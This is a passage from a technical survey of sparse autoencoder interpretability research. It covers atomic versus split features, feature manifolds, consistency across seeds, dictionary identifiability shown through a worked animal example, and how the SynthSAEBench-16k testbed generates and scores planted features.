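The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence about the language model's own features. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may be ordinary error from using only about four parts per latent. The rest may be specific to individual latents, since a dictionary of 2,304 entries can't give each of 49,152 latents its own entry. If GPT-2 does have an "Einstein" feature, and the SAE's latent for it has absorbed "scientist" and "German", as the "Lily" latent absorbed "female name", the meta-SAE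 would recover the shared parts but not the part specific to Einstein. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, because their training also rewards sparsity.

Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight data sets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by data set.

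### A case for atomic features at several levels

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most recent defence of atomic features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has *M* features and that every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most *K* of their directions. They also assume that the features' strengths can be recovered from the vector, that every combination of *K* features occurs, and that strengths vary freely. They prove that, under these assumptions, no dictionary of the same kind can describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* latents per input. A dictionary with fewer than *M* latents in total must use at least 2*K* on some inputs.

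The theorem is consistent with the coloured shapes example, where nine combined latents describe the data more sparsely than six separate ones, because those colours and shapes have fixed strengths. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, a single "blue square" latent matches only one ratio between them, and no finite number of latents can cover every ratio. The theorem's conditions also exclude strict hierarchies, since they require some inputs to have "comma" without "punctuation". In hierarchies the directions are not unique, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate result about when latents fire.

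They also prove that an SAE with too few latents still recovers the most common features if its L0 is suitable. As the dictionary grows, it should keep these features and add rarer ones. Splitting would then be temporary. A broad latent would disappear at medium dictionary sizes and return when the dictionary has room for both it and the narrower latents it split into.

The researchers tested these predictions with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. When the researchers instead compared when and how strongly the latents fired, the share with counterparts was 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

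They also found a broad latent that disappeared in a larger SAE and came back in an even larger one. In the 512-latent SAE for Google's embedding model, one latent fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24 to 39% of the examples for three of these prefixes, which now had latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, an "a" latent again fired on at least 93% of the examples for each prefix, while separate latents fired on the longer prefixes.

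But the larger SAEs could use more latents at once, up to 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the broad latent was apparently lost because L0 was too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low or too high, and that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If so, part of the evidence for splitting comes from the choice of L0, which researchers could change.

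The largest SAE for Google's model contained 114,762 parent-and-child pairs, including "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns" in one chain. Dorrell's result makes such pairs hard to explain under the standard loss, but the loss for a TopK SAE doesn't penalize total activation strength. If language models are similar, they may have one correct set of features that spans several levels of detail and includes both "food" and "potatoes". Peng and colleagues have tested only embedding models so far, and they name the activations passed between a language model's layers as a natural next step. Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes also doesn't prove that the model uses the shared directions.

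### Features with no smallest part

Both hypotheses treat features as separate items, but some features may be continuous. Leask and colleagues mention the days of the week in GPT-2, for which a group of SAE latents traces out a cycle. A feature whose values form a curve or surface in activation space is called a feature manifold. An SAE can cover a circle with latents that each fire on one arc, and it can always make the arcs narrower, so splitting such a feature would have no natural end.

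Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with the standard loss on points from a circle. As they added latents, the loss could keep falling slowly until there were dozens. On higher-dimensional spheres, it could keep falling until there were at least 10,000. The extra latents only divide the manifold more finely, so they may leave the SAE with less capacity for other features.

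To estimate how serious this is, Michaud and colleagues treated training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents *N*. If *β* is smaller, the number of features found grows only as

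$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were ordinary, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

It is not known whether real SAEs behave this way, but some of the evidence is reassuring. Every point on the circle was the same distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues also tested a setting they consider more realistic, in which this distance varies, as it does if a feature can be weak or strong. There, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. A circle would therefore need about four.

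Dense tiling would produce many latents with almost identical directions, so they also looked for such latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. Heavy tiling therefore seems uncommon in these SAEs, at least in a form this test can detect.

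Manifolds may also be compatible with a list of atomic features. Peng and colleagues show that features can form a manifold just because their strengths are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced manifolds for dates and colours. In that case, a testbed builder could plant the separate features and give them correlated strengths.

### Different seeds, different latents

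If a model had one natural set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs of the same size should return the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

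Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared only 42% of their latents when they were trained with different random seeds and had about 32,000 latents each. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, a typical SAE had about 35% of its latents unmatched in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore probably misses many meaningful latents that would have appeared with another seed.

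Agreement between SAEs was lower for larger dictionaries, higher after longer training, and lower for TopK SAEs than for SAEs trained with the standard loss. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close counterpart. They used the standard loss and required only a similar decoder direction, not a one-to-one match. Much of the gap between 94% and 30% may come from such differences.

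Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that researchers can raise the agreement between SAEs by selecting for it. They measured agreement by matching the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity between the matched decoder directions. This average, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from order and sign. For each SAE design, they chose the settings with the highest agreement across three runs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an MCC of 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

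An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't directly contradict Paulo and Belrose, because it doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. Latents' similarity to their partners also varied widely with how often they fired, averaging 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common. If narrow latents fire less often than broad ones, agreement should be weakest at the fine level of detail, where it is most needed to decide whether the splits are real.

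Song and colleagues also show that seeds can disagree even when true features exist. They trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with planted features, then measured the MCC between two SAEs and between an SAE and the planted directions.

| Planted features | Latents | MCC with planted features | MCC between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the SAEs had twice as many latents as there were planted features. They recovered the planted features well, but the extra latents differed between seeds. In a smaller test with 16 latents and 16 planted features, the MCC with the planted features was 0.97. Variation between seeds is therefore weak evidence against the existence of true features, particularly in large dictionaries. Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence for true features, because if a "blue square" latent lowers the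 loss, every seed may learn it whether or not the model has such a feature.

### What to plant under each hypothesis

If the finest splits are the true features, a testbed builder should plant many narrow features in tight clusters of similar directions. A broad latent is then an incomplete but useful summary of its cluster, and the score should distinguish it from a latent that mixes unrelated features. The score should also allow for dictionary size, since a small SAE can't represent every feature in a cluster separately.

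If Till is right, the builder should plant fewer features, make them nearly perpendicular, and have some of them occur together often. A latent that represents a combination of features is then an error, however interpretable it looks. The features' strengths should vary independently in at least some versions of the test, because fixed strengths strongly favor combined latents. The data should also include rare features, so that the score reflects whether combined latents have displaced them.

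Under the theory of Peng and colleagues, a testbed should plant parents and children together, and an SAE should return both. A missing parent counts as an error only if the SAE had enough latents and a high enough L0 to represent it, so the builder should vary both settings before attributing the error to the SAE's design. Direction-based scores also need care, because the directions in a strict hierarchy are not unique even when it is clear which inputs each latent should fire on.

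When a testbed plants a manifold that is not made of separate features, the planted item is a whole circle or surface. One SAE might divide a circle into 8 arcs and another into 24, and neither division is in the data. A score could measure how well each group of latents reconstructs positions on the circle, but to match latents one-to-one with planted directions, the testbed's builder would have to pick an arbitrary set of points on it.

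A language model may contain features of all these kinds, so a testbed builder can't just choose the most plausible hypothesis for the whole model. An SAE that scores well on perpendicular combinations may do badly on tight groups or circles. Separate tests with separate scores would reveal this, but a single list of features at one level of detail would not.

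## When two dictionaries describe the same data equally well

A testbed builder who plants a parent feature and its children hopes that an SAE will recover those same features. Other sets of features can fit the same activations perfectly, as an invented example with a family of four animals shows. The numbers in the example come from hand calculation.

### The animal example

Let $p$, $c_1$, $c_2$, $c_3$ and $c_4$ be five directions of length 1, all at right angles. The parent $p$ stands for "animal", and the children stand for whatever is distinctive about dogs, cats, horses and cows. Every input contains exactly one animal, the four kinds are equally common, and every strength is 1:

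$$x = p + c_i$$

The tree dictionary has five latents, $p$ and the four $c_i$. It reconstructs every input exactly, with two latents firing each time. The kinds dictionary has four latents, one for each whole animal:

$$k_i = \frac{p + c_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

It also reconstructs every input exactly, but with only one latent firing, at strength √2. (The example ignores the SAE's offset, which could supply $p$ for free because $p$ is always present. In a larger testbed most inputs would contain no animal, so the offset could not do this.)

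Two builders could generate identical data from these two lists. One plants the tree, while the other plants four kinds with no separate "animal" feature, using directions that have a cosine similarity of 1/2 with one another. An SAE is trained only on the vectors, so it can't distinguish which builder made them.

### How good a single coarse latent can be

An SAE with only one latent for the whole family reconstructs the inputs best when that latent points along the average input, $m = p + (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)/4$. It then reconstructs every animal as $m$. The squared length of $m$ is 1.25 and that of each input is 2, so the reconstruction keeps 62.5% of each input's squared length.

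If the builder had instead planted four kinds at right angles to one another, with no shared parent, a latent along their average would keep only 25%. A latent that reconstructs dogs perfectly and ignores the other kinds would also keep 25%, so the broad latent has no advantage. Whether a coarse answer can be good therefore depends on the directions the builder chose.

Between these cases the quality changes gradually. If the parent has strength *a* and the children have strength 1, the average direction keeps

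$$\frac{a^2 + 1/4}{a^2 + 1}$$

of the squared length. This is 25% when *a* is 0, 62.5% when it is 1 and 85% when it is 2.

With two or three latents, an SAE can divide the kinds into groups and give each group one latent along its average.

| Latents, one firing at a time | Kept with a shared parent | Kept with four perpendicular kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% |
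| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Two latents keep 75% however the animals are grouped, whether they separate dogs and cats from horses and cows or dogs from everything else. The data therefore don't support an intermediate level such as "pet". A builder who wanted one would have to add a direction that only dogs and cats share.

The shares in the table are not explained variance. If every input contains an animal, the coarse latent always outputs the average vector, so it explains none of the variance. If only 10% of inputs contain an animal and the rest are zero, the same latent explains 60%.

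Peng and colleagues explain their prediction of temporary splitting with a similar family, in which "pet" is the parent of "dog" and "cat". A single latent mixes the parent with a little of each child. With two latents, one represents "pet" and "dog" together, and the other represents "pet" and "cat". With three, each feature can have its own latent, which fires exactly when that feature is present.

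### The parent can be any vector

Take any vector $v$, add it to the parent and subtract it from every child. Each input stays the same:

$$(p + v) + (c_i - v) = p + c_i$$

Activations alone therefore can't fix the parent's direction in this example. Some choices of $v$ give dictionaries that read quite differently:

| Choice of *v* | Parent latent | Child latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $p$ | $c_i$ | 2 |
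| The average of the four children | $m$, the average animal | How each kind differs from the average | 2 |
| $c_1$ | A whole dog | None for dogs, $c_i - c_1$ for the others | 1.75 |
| $-p$ | None | Whole animals, as in the kinds dictionary | 1 |

In the third row, the dog is the standard animal and a cat is a dog plus a correction. The reconstruction is perfect, though this seems an odd way to describe cats. The last row shows that the tree and the kinds dictionary belong to one continuous family of solutions.

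Requiring all five directions to be perpendicular does not restore $p$ either. If $v = \tfrac{2}{5}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 - p)$, the result is another set of five perpendicular directions of length 1. Its parent is

$$p' = \tfrac{3}{5}\,p + \tfrac{2}{5}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with $p$. The four inputs span a four-dimensional subspace, and $p$ lies partly outside it. Reflecting the whole space across that subspace leaves every input in place but moves $p$ to $p'$. In spaces with more than five dimensions, rotations do the same job, so there are infinitely many perpendicular trees. Till's proposed penalty on similar directions would count against the kinds dictionary, whose latents have a similarity of 1/2, but it would not determine which tree is right.

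### Data that weaken or break the tie

The tie depends on the parent always appearing with exactly one child at a fixed strength, as it does in the example. A testbed builder can relax each of these conditions, with a different result for each.

**The parent sometimes occurs alone.** Suppose some inputs are just $p$, an animal of no particular kind. Shifting the parent by $v$ now leaves an error on these inputs. The four kinds latents can't reconstruct them either, since even all four together miss 20% of $p$'s squared length. But adding a fifth latent along $p$ makes the kinds dictionary exact again. This latent fires only on animals of no particular kind, so it is the leftover category that absorption produces. The dictionary now has the same number of latents as the tree and a lower L0. The proof by Chanin and colleagues also covers dictionaries between these two, where each child latent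 takes on a share *δ* of the parent. Inputs that are just $p$ help an SAE find the direction $p$, but they don't determine whether the latent along $p$ should fire on dogs.

**Strengths vary independently.** Let each input be $s\,p + t\,c_i$, where *s* and *t* vary separately. The inputs of each kind now fill part of a plane, and any two of the four planes meet only along $p$. An exact dictionary with an L0 of 2 needs two latents in every plane. A latent along $p$ lies in all four planes, while any other latent lies in at most one. The SAE therefore needs five latents if one of them points along $p$ and eight if none does, so the smallest exact dictionary must include the parent direction.

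The children remain loose. Peng and colleagues point out that any multiple of the parent can be taken out of a child's direction if the parent latent fires more strongly to compensate:

$$s\,p + t\,c_i = (s + \lambda t)\,p + t\,(c_i - \lambda p)$$

This works for every *λ* of zero or more, and both latents still fire on exactly the same inputs.

Small variations also break the tie only slightly. A kinds latent misses $(s-t)^2/2$ of an input's squared length. If *s* and *t* both average 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, it misses about 0.5% on average, so an SAE may still learn kinds latents if its training objective rewards a lower L0 at all. If *t* is always proportional to *s*, the kinds stay exact and the tie is as complete as before. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scale each child's strength with its parent's, reasoning that the intensity of "golden retriever" should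 follow that of "dog". This is plausible, but it moves the data towards the tie.

**Children occur together.** An input with both a dog and a cat could be $p + c_1 + c_2$. Subtracting an input with only a dog leaves $c_2$, so the data now contain evidence about the cat direction. Adding the dog and cat latents from the kinds dictionary counts the parent twice, and even their best combination misses 11% of the input's squared length. An SAE that used one latent per input would need 15 latents to describe every possible group of the four kinds, while the tree still needs five.

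This depends on how the testbed's builder counts the parent when children co-occur. In *HiPACE*'s model, each child adds its own copy of the parent $p$, so a dog and a cat together give $2p + c_1 + c_2$. The kinds dictionary then fits the data exactly, and the shift by $v$ still works. So two testbeds can both include co-occurring children but differ in whether their data favour the tree.

### What the uniqueness theorems require

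Long before SAEs, mathematicians found conditions under which sparse data determine the dictionary that produced them, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Exclusive children violate these conditions.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each input combines at most *k* of *m* directions. They also assume the spark condition, under which two different combinations of at most *k* directions never give the same vector. The tree dictionary satisfies this condition because its directions are perpendicular. The data requirement is harder to meet, because one of their theorems requires *k* + 1 inputs, with random strengths, from every possible set of *k* directions. A dictionary recovered from such data is unique with probability one.

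Five directions taken two at a time give 10 sets, so 30 inputs suffice. The animal data include only four of these sets, since no input combines $c_1$ and $c_2$ without $p$. Each set also supplies just one vector, because the strengths are fixed. More animal photographs would only repeat the same four vectors.

Even without hierarchies, the requirement is about 450 million inputs for 100 features taken five at a time. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments suggest far fewer are needed in practice.

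*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the data need not include every set. One of its remaining conditions is the singleton intersection property, which requires that, for each feature, no other feature appears in all the observed sets that contain it.

"Animal" passes this test because it occurs with four different children. "Dog" fails because every set that contains it also contains "animal", and this would still be true if dogs and cats could occur together. Garfinkle and Hillar do not discuss hierarchies, but this result follows from their definition. It also matches the geometry of the planes, where varied strengths determine the parent's direction but not the children's. Their theorem also requires every feature to belong to the same number of sets, but a parent with several exclusive children belongs to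 more sets than each child does.

These theorems concern which dictionaries can reconstruct the data with at most *k* latents. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, instead study the total strength of the latents, which the standard SAE loss penalises. They assume that features occur independently, that strengths follow a bell curve around zero, and that there are only as many directions as dimensions. If the directions are also different enough from one another, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability, meaning no small change to it lowers the total strength. For *K* features, this takes only about a constant times *K* log *K* inputs, rather than one batch for every combination.

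This result is weaker than uniqueness, because there can be other local minima. In the animal example, the tree is not even a local minimum. The formula for absorption with unit-length directions shows that moving any small share *δ* of the parent into each child lowers the total strength. The result therefore requires the features to be independent.

### Newer theorems for sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adapt these ideas to SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They give conditions under which two training runs must return nearly the same dictionary and the same strengths. Reconstruction must be accurate, and latents that are used together must be nearly perpendicular. The data must also include, for each latent, pairs of inputs that have only that latent in common. "Dog" fails again here, because any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal".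 Finally, strengths must vary over a range.

Their experiments show how much more similar SAEs from different runs can become when the planted data are sufficiently varied. They planted 4,096 features at random in 768 dimensions, with no hierarchy. Across runs, the decoder directions of ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.61. Allowing negative strengths, encouraging active latents to be perpendicular and using a more powerful encoder raised this to 0.999. On activations from Pythia 160M, the same changes lowered the reconstruction error, but the similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for ordinary SAEs.

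Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to difficulties in training. Hierarchies in language could also contribute, because they may allow different dictionaries to fit the data equally well, and better training can't choose between those. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. That may be true of the SAE, but training can't add combinations that are missing from the data.

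Two further results show how much the starting list of features matters. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) handles an unknown number of features by identifying the smallest set that explains the data. For the animals, the kinds dictionary is smaller than the tree. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under two conditions: features are so rare that each nearly always occurs alone, and no two directions have a positive inner product. The tree violates the first condition because $p$ and $c_i$ always occur together. The kinds satisfy the first but violate the second because their directions have an inner product of 1/2.

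Peng and colleagues' result on when latents fire in a hierarchy comes closest to covering the example. Each of its families has a parent and two children, and exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. But the result requires the strengths of parent and child to vary over a wide range of combinations, and they don't in the original animal data.

### Solutions where training can get stuck

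Even if a single dictionary were best, training might not find it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any of the features.

Tang and colleagues also find many partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. In their simplest example, two perpendicular features never occur together. One latent fires on both and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while a second latent never fires. Giving each feature its own latent would bring the loss to zero, but this requires changing the encoder and decoder together. They prove that a partial minimum exists for every way of dividing the features among latents, provided that an encoder can produce that division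 and at least one latent gets several features.

If the planted features are the four kinds, a latent along the average animal, with no other latents firing, is such a partial minimum. Tang and colleagues would call it spurious and polysemantic. But their definition of polysemantic depends only on how many planted features a latent responds to, not on what those features share, so it applies equally whether the latent keeps 62.5% of the squared length or 25%. Someone who had planted "animal" might see the 62.5% latent as a sensible summary and the 25% latent as a failure.

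The theory also covers hierarchies in a limited way. It approximates the loss using only inputs with one feature present. In the tree, every input contains two features, so the approximate loss is zero for every dictionary and can't distinguish good ones from bad. Its theorem on absorption avoids this problem by treating a parent as a set of sub-concepts with no separate direction. The theorem shows that an encoder can produce the pattern in which one sub-concept is missing from the set, but not how often training produces this pattern.

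Tang and colleagues reduce the number of possible solutions by fixing some latents close to known directions (feature anchoring). In a testbed with 1,000 planted features, this raised TopK SAEs' recovery rate from 84.9% to 87.6%, excluding the anchored features. For real data, they anchor latents to the average vector of a labelled group. For "animal" this would be $m$ rather than $p$, so anchoring would determine which of the tied solutions the SAE learns.

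### What makes a decomposition valid

Shi and colleagues observe that reconstruction alone can't identify features, and that positive results rely on further assumptions or more access to the system. The animal example shows how much the choice of criterion matters.

| Criterion | Tree | Kinds | Average animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length kept | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Latents in the dictionary | 5 | 4 | 1 |
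| L0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total strength per input | 2 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Bits needed to say which latents fire | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent fires on every animal | Yes | No | Yes |

The average animal alone does not fully reconstruct the data, while the tree and the kinds reconstruct it equally well. Sparsity favours the kinds. They also meet the conditions that Dorrell derives for optimal dictionaries. Mutually exclusive latents meet these conditions, whatever their directions, if each is inactive on at least half the inputs. Each kind is absent from 75% of inputs, so the kinds qualify. The tree fails the conditions because its children fire only when the parent does.

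Which dictionary has the shorter description length depends on how the term is defined. Peng and colleagues use it for the largest number of latents that fire on any input, which favours the kinds. In information theory it usually means the number of bits needed to transmit the data. The parent latent in the tree always fires, so the sender only has to specify which of the four children is present. This takes two bits, the same as naming one of four kinds. The kinds save bits only in sending the dictionary itself, which has one vector fewer. The average animal needs no bits, but transmitting the exact inputs would also require sending the missing 37.5%.

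None of these criteria reflects how the model uses the activations. If a later layer uses "animal" regardless of kind, that is a reason to want one latent that fires on every animal, even if that raises L0. If later layers use only the individual kinds, the tree's parent latent is unnecessary. A model could also do both, perhaps using "animal" to choose a verb and "dog" to choose a breed.

Knowing what a later layer computes still doesn't determine the parent's direction. Suppose the layer measures "animal" by taking the inner product of its input with $p$. The result is 1 for every animal, but it would also be 1 with $p'$, the parent from the second perpendicular tree. The two inner products differ only on vectors that never occur in the data.

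Interventions can reach those vectors, so they are a form of the additional access that Shi and colleagues describe. If the layer measures along $p$, adding $p$ to an activation raises the result by 1, adding $p'$ raises it by 0.6, and adding $c_1$ leaves it unchanged. Exchanging a dog for a cat would not distinguish the dictionaries, because the start and end points are ordinary inputs and both dictionaries describe the same change. The interventions that can distinguish them produce unnatural activations. For example, adding $p$ to a dog's activation gives $2p + c_1$, which the network never normally receives, so its response may not reflect how it usually works.

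*HiPACE* reports an experiment of this kind on Pythia 160M, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 made the model favour the name of the parent category. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had less effect. However, adding a child's direction produced the same median shift as adding the parent's. *HiPACE* therefore attributes the effect to the subspace the family occupies rather than to a unique parent direction.

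Such a result fits both dictionaries. A kinds latent contains part of the parent, so in the animal example adding $k_1$ would raise the "animal" measurement by 0.71. An experiment would favour the tree only if it removed the shared part from the child's direction and showed that the remainder no longer affects the category. This experiment won't work on a testbed of generated vectors, which has no later layers to affect, so the builder's list of planted features has to take their place.

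## How a testbed plants features and scores the answers

SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard data set in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's testbed, contains thousands of families much like the four animals, so they had to choose between a tree and whole kinds, and they chose the tree. The choice hardly arises in many other testbeds, which plant a flat list of unrelated features or score SAEs on models that play board games. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's settings are public, so we can work out how close their data come to the tie in the animal example and how much the scores depend on the list.

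### How SynthSAEBench-16k generates an activation

The data set has 16,384 planted features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction starts as a random vector of length 1, and a short optimisation then pushes the directions apart. Because there are 21 times as many directions as dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour still averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have similar overlap if it stored a billion features.

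Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 85 features. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree. The builders number the features from the most common to the rarest and fill the trees level by level, so a child never has a higher planned frequency than its parent.

| Level | Features | Numbers | Planned frequency |
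|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 1–128 | 40% to 3.3% |
| Children | 512 | 129–640 | 3.3% to 1.3% |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 641–2,688 | 1.3% to 0.5% |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 2,689–10,880 | 0.5% to 0.12% |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 10,881–16,384 | 0.12% to 0.05% |

The frequencies are Zipfian, which means that they fall as a power of a feature's rank, as word frequencies do. Here they follow one over the square root of the rank, rescaled to run from 40% to 0.05%. (The figures for the levels in between come from applying that rule by hand.)

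To make an activation, the program first randomly chooses which features are present, with weak random correlations between them. It then removes every child whose parent is absent. If several children of the same parent remain, it keeps one at random. It draws each remaining feature's strength from a bell curve whose average falls steadily from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The spread of the curve also differs from feature to feature.

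Next, the program scales each child's strength by its parent's:

$$c_{\text{child}} = c^{0}_{\text{child}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{parent}}}{\mu_{\text{parent}}}$$

Here $c^{0}_{\text{child}}$ is the strength first drawn for the child and $\mu_{\text{parent}}$ is the parent's average strength. If "dog" is 20% stronger than its average on some input, "golden retriever" also becomes 20% stronger. The program then adds up the directions, weighted by strength, and adds a small constant offset. A typical activation contains 34 features.

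Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, a quarter of the number of planted features, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well. The numbering determines which features such an SAE would ideally find. These are the 4,096 most common, made up of the top three levels of every tree (2,688 features) and 1,408 great-grandchildren. Each tree has 64 great-grandchildren, so 22 trees are complete and the other 106 stop one level short. The artificial SAE that Chanin used as a perfect reference has exactly these 4,096 directions, so it represents some families at four levels of detail and others at three only because of where the cutoff falls.

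### Several levels on one list

A testbed like this lists "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" as separate features, so an SAE does not have to choose between them. An SAE with fewer latents than there are planted features can also leave out whole levels without losing points. A dictionary of any 4,096 planted directions gets full marks on all three scores described below if its latents fire at the right times. This is true even of the 4,096 rarest features, which would reconstruct the data badly.

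But the list of planted features fixes how the levels combine. The direction for "golden retriever" is random and almost perpendicular to the direction for "dog", so it represents only what a golden retriever adds to a dog. The complete representation of a golden retriever, including "dog" and "animal", is a sum of planted directions and is not on the list. If the builder had instead planted one direction for each complete breed, the directions for retrievers and poodles would have been much more similar.

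Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks partly accounts for concepts that are not on the list of planted features. He suggests that a language model may represent "is the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. To imitate this, he tests whether simple classifiers can use an SAE's latents to recognise combinations of planted features, such as "features 12 and 123 together, or feature 1,037". The scores that compare latents directly with the planted list do not account for such combinations.

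### Why merged latents are nearly exact in this data

In the animal example, the tree and the kinds tie because every parent appears with exactly one child and the ratio of their strengths is fixed. The settings of SynthSAEBench-16k nearly meet both conditions. The figures that follow are hand calculations from those settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report them.

The 128th root has a planned frequency of 3.3%, and each of its four children has a planned frequency of 1.3%. The children can't occur without the root or alongside one another, so their combined frequency can't exceed the root's 3.3%, but the planned total is 5.3%. The program raises the chance of drawing each child to make up for the draws it will remove, but according to the software's manual, Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, full compensation may be impossible when children are exclusive. In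 this case, the root almost never occurs without a child.

Across all the trees, an active parent has an active child about 95% of the time. The main exceptions are the most common roots, the first of which has an active child only about a third of the time. The same calculation gives an average of about 34 features per activation, of which about 25 are among the 4,096 most common. Both numbers match the published ones, which suggests the calculation describes the generator well even though it ignores the weak correlations.

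The ratio of strengths follows from the scaling formula. Dividing both sides by the parent's strength gives

$$\frac{c_{\text{child}}}{c_{\text{parent}}} = \frac{c^{0}_{\text{child}}}{\mu_{\text{parent}}}$$

The parent's own variation cancels out of the ratio, so only the child's first draw makes the ratio vary. For a typical child, the standard deviation of that draw is about 12% of its average.

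An SAE could have one latent for parent and child together, pointing at their average mixture. If the average ratio of their strengths is close to 1, the share of the pair's squared length that this latent misses is about a quarter of the ratio's variance. The variance averages about 0.02, so the latent misses about 0.5%. Without the scaling by the parent's strength, it would miss about 1%. A single latent for a chain of root, child, grandchild and great-grandchild would miss only about 1.3%.

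The merged latent misses only about a hundredth of the squared length of one planted feature. Merging also frees a latent, which the SAE can use to reconstruct another feature that it would otherwise have left out. The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained leave roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the extra error would be hard to see in their reconstruction figures.

At the recommended width, merging can't give every complete chain its own latent, because there are 8,192 complete chains and only 4,096 latents. Parents that sometimes occur alone also need their own latents, as in the version of the animal example where some animals are of no particular kind.

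There is some evidence that trained SAEs respond to this incentive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that some designs score better with an L0 of 20 than with the true value of about 25, and they attribute the difference to absorption. An SAE that represents many parents and children together needs fewer active latents than there are active planted features.

### Three scores

The benchmark scores an SAE by comparing it with the list of planted features in three ways. The SAE has *L* latents with decoder directions $w_j$, and the list has *N* features with directions $d_i$, all of length 1.

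The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with planted features one to one, choosing the pairing *M* with the highest total similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\;\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The score's denominator is the number of pairs, which equals the size of the smaller dictionary. Unpaired entries in the larger dictionary don't affect the score.

Uniqueness and F1 use a looser match. Each latent gets the planted feature whose direction is most similar to its own, and several latents may get the same one:

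$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |w_j \cdot d_i| \qquad\quad \text{Uniqueness} = \frac{|\{i^*(1),\dots,i^*(L)\}|}{L}$$

Uniqueness is thus the number of different features that the latents match, divided by the number of latents.

For F1, the scorer treats each latent as a detector for its matched feature. Precision $P_j$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall $R_j$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The score is the average over latents:

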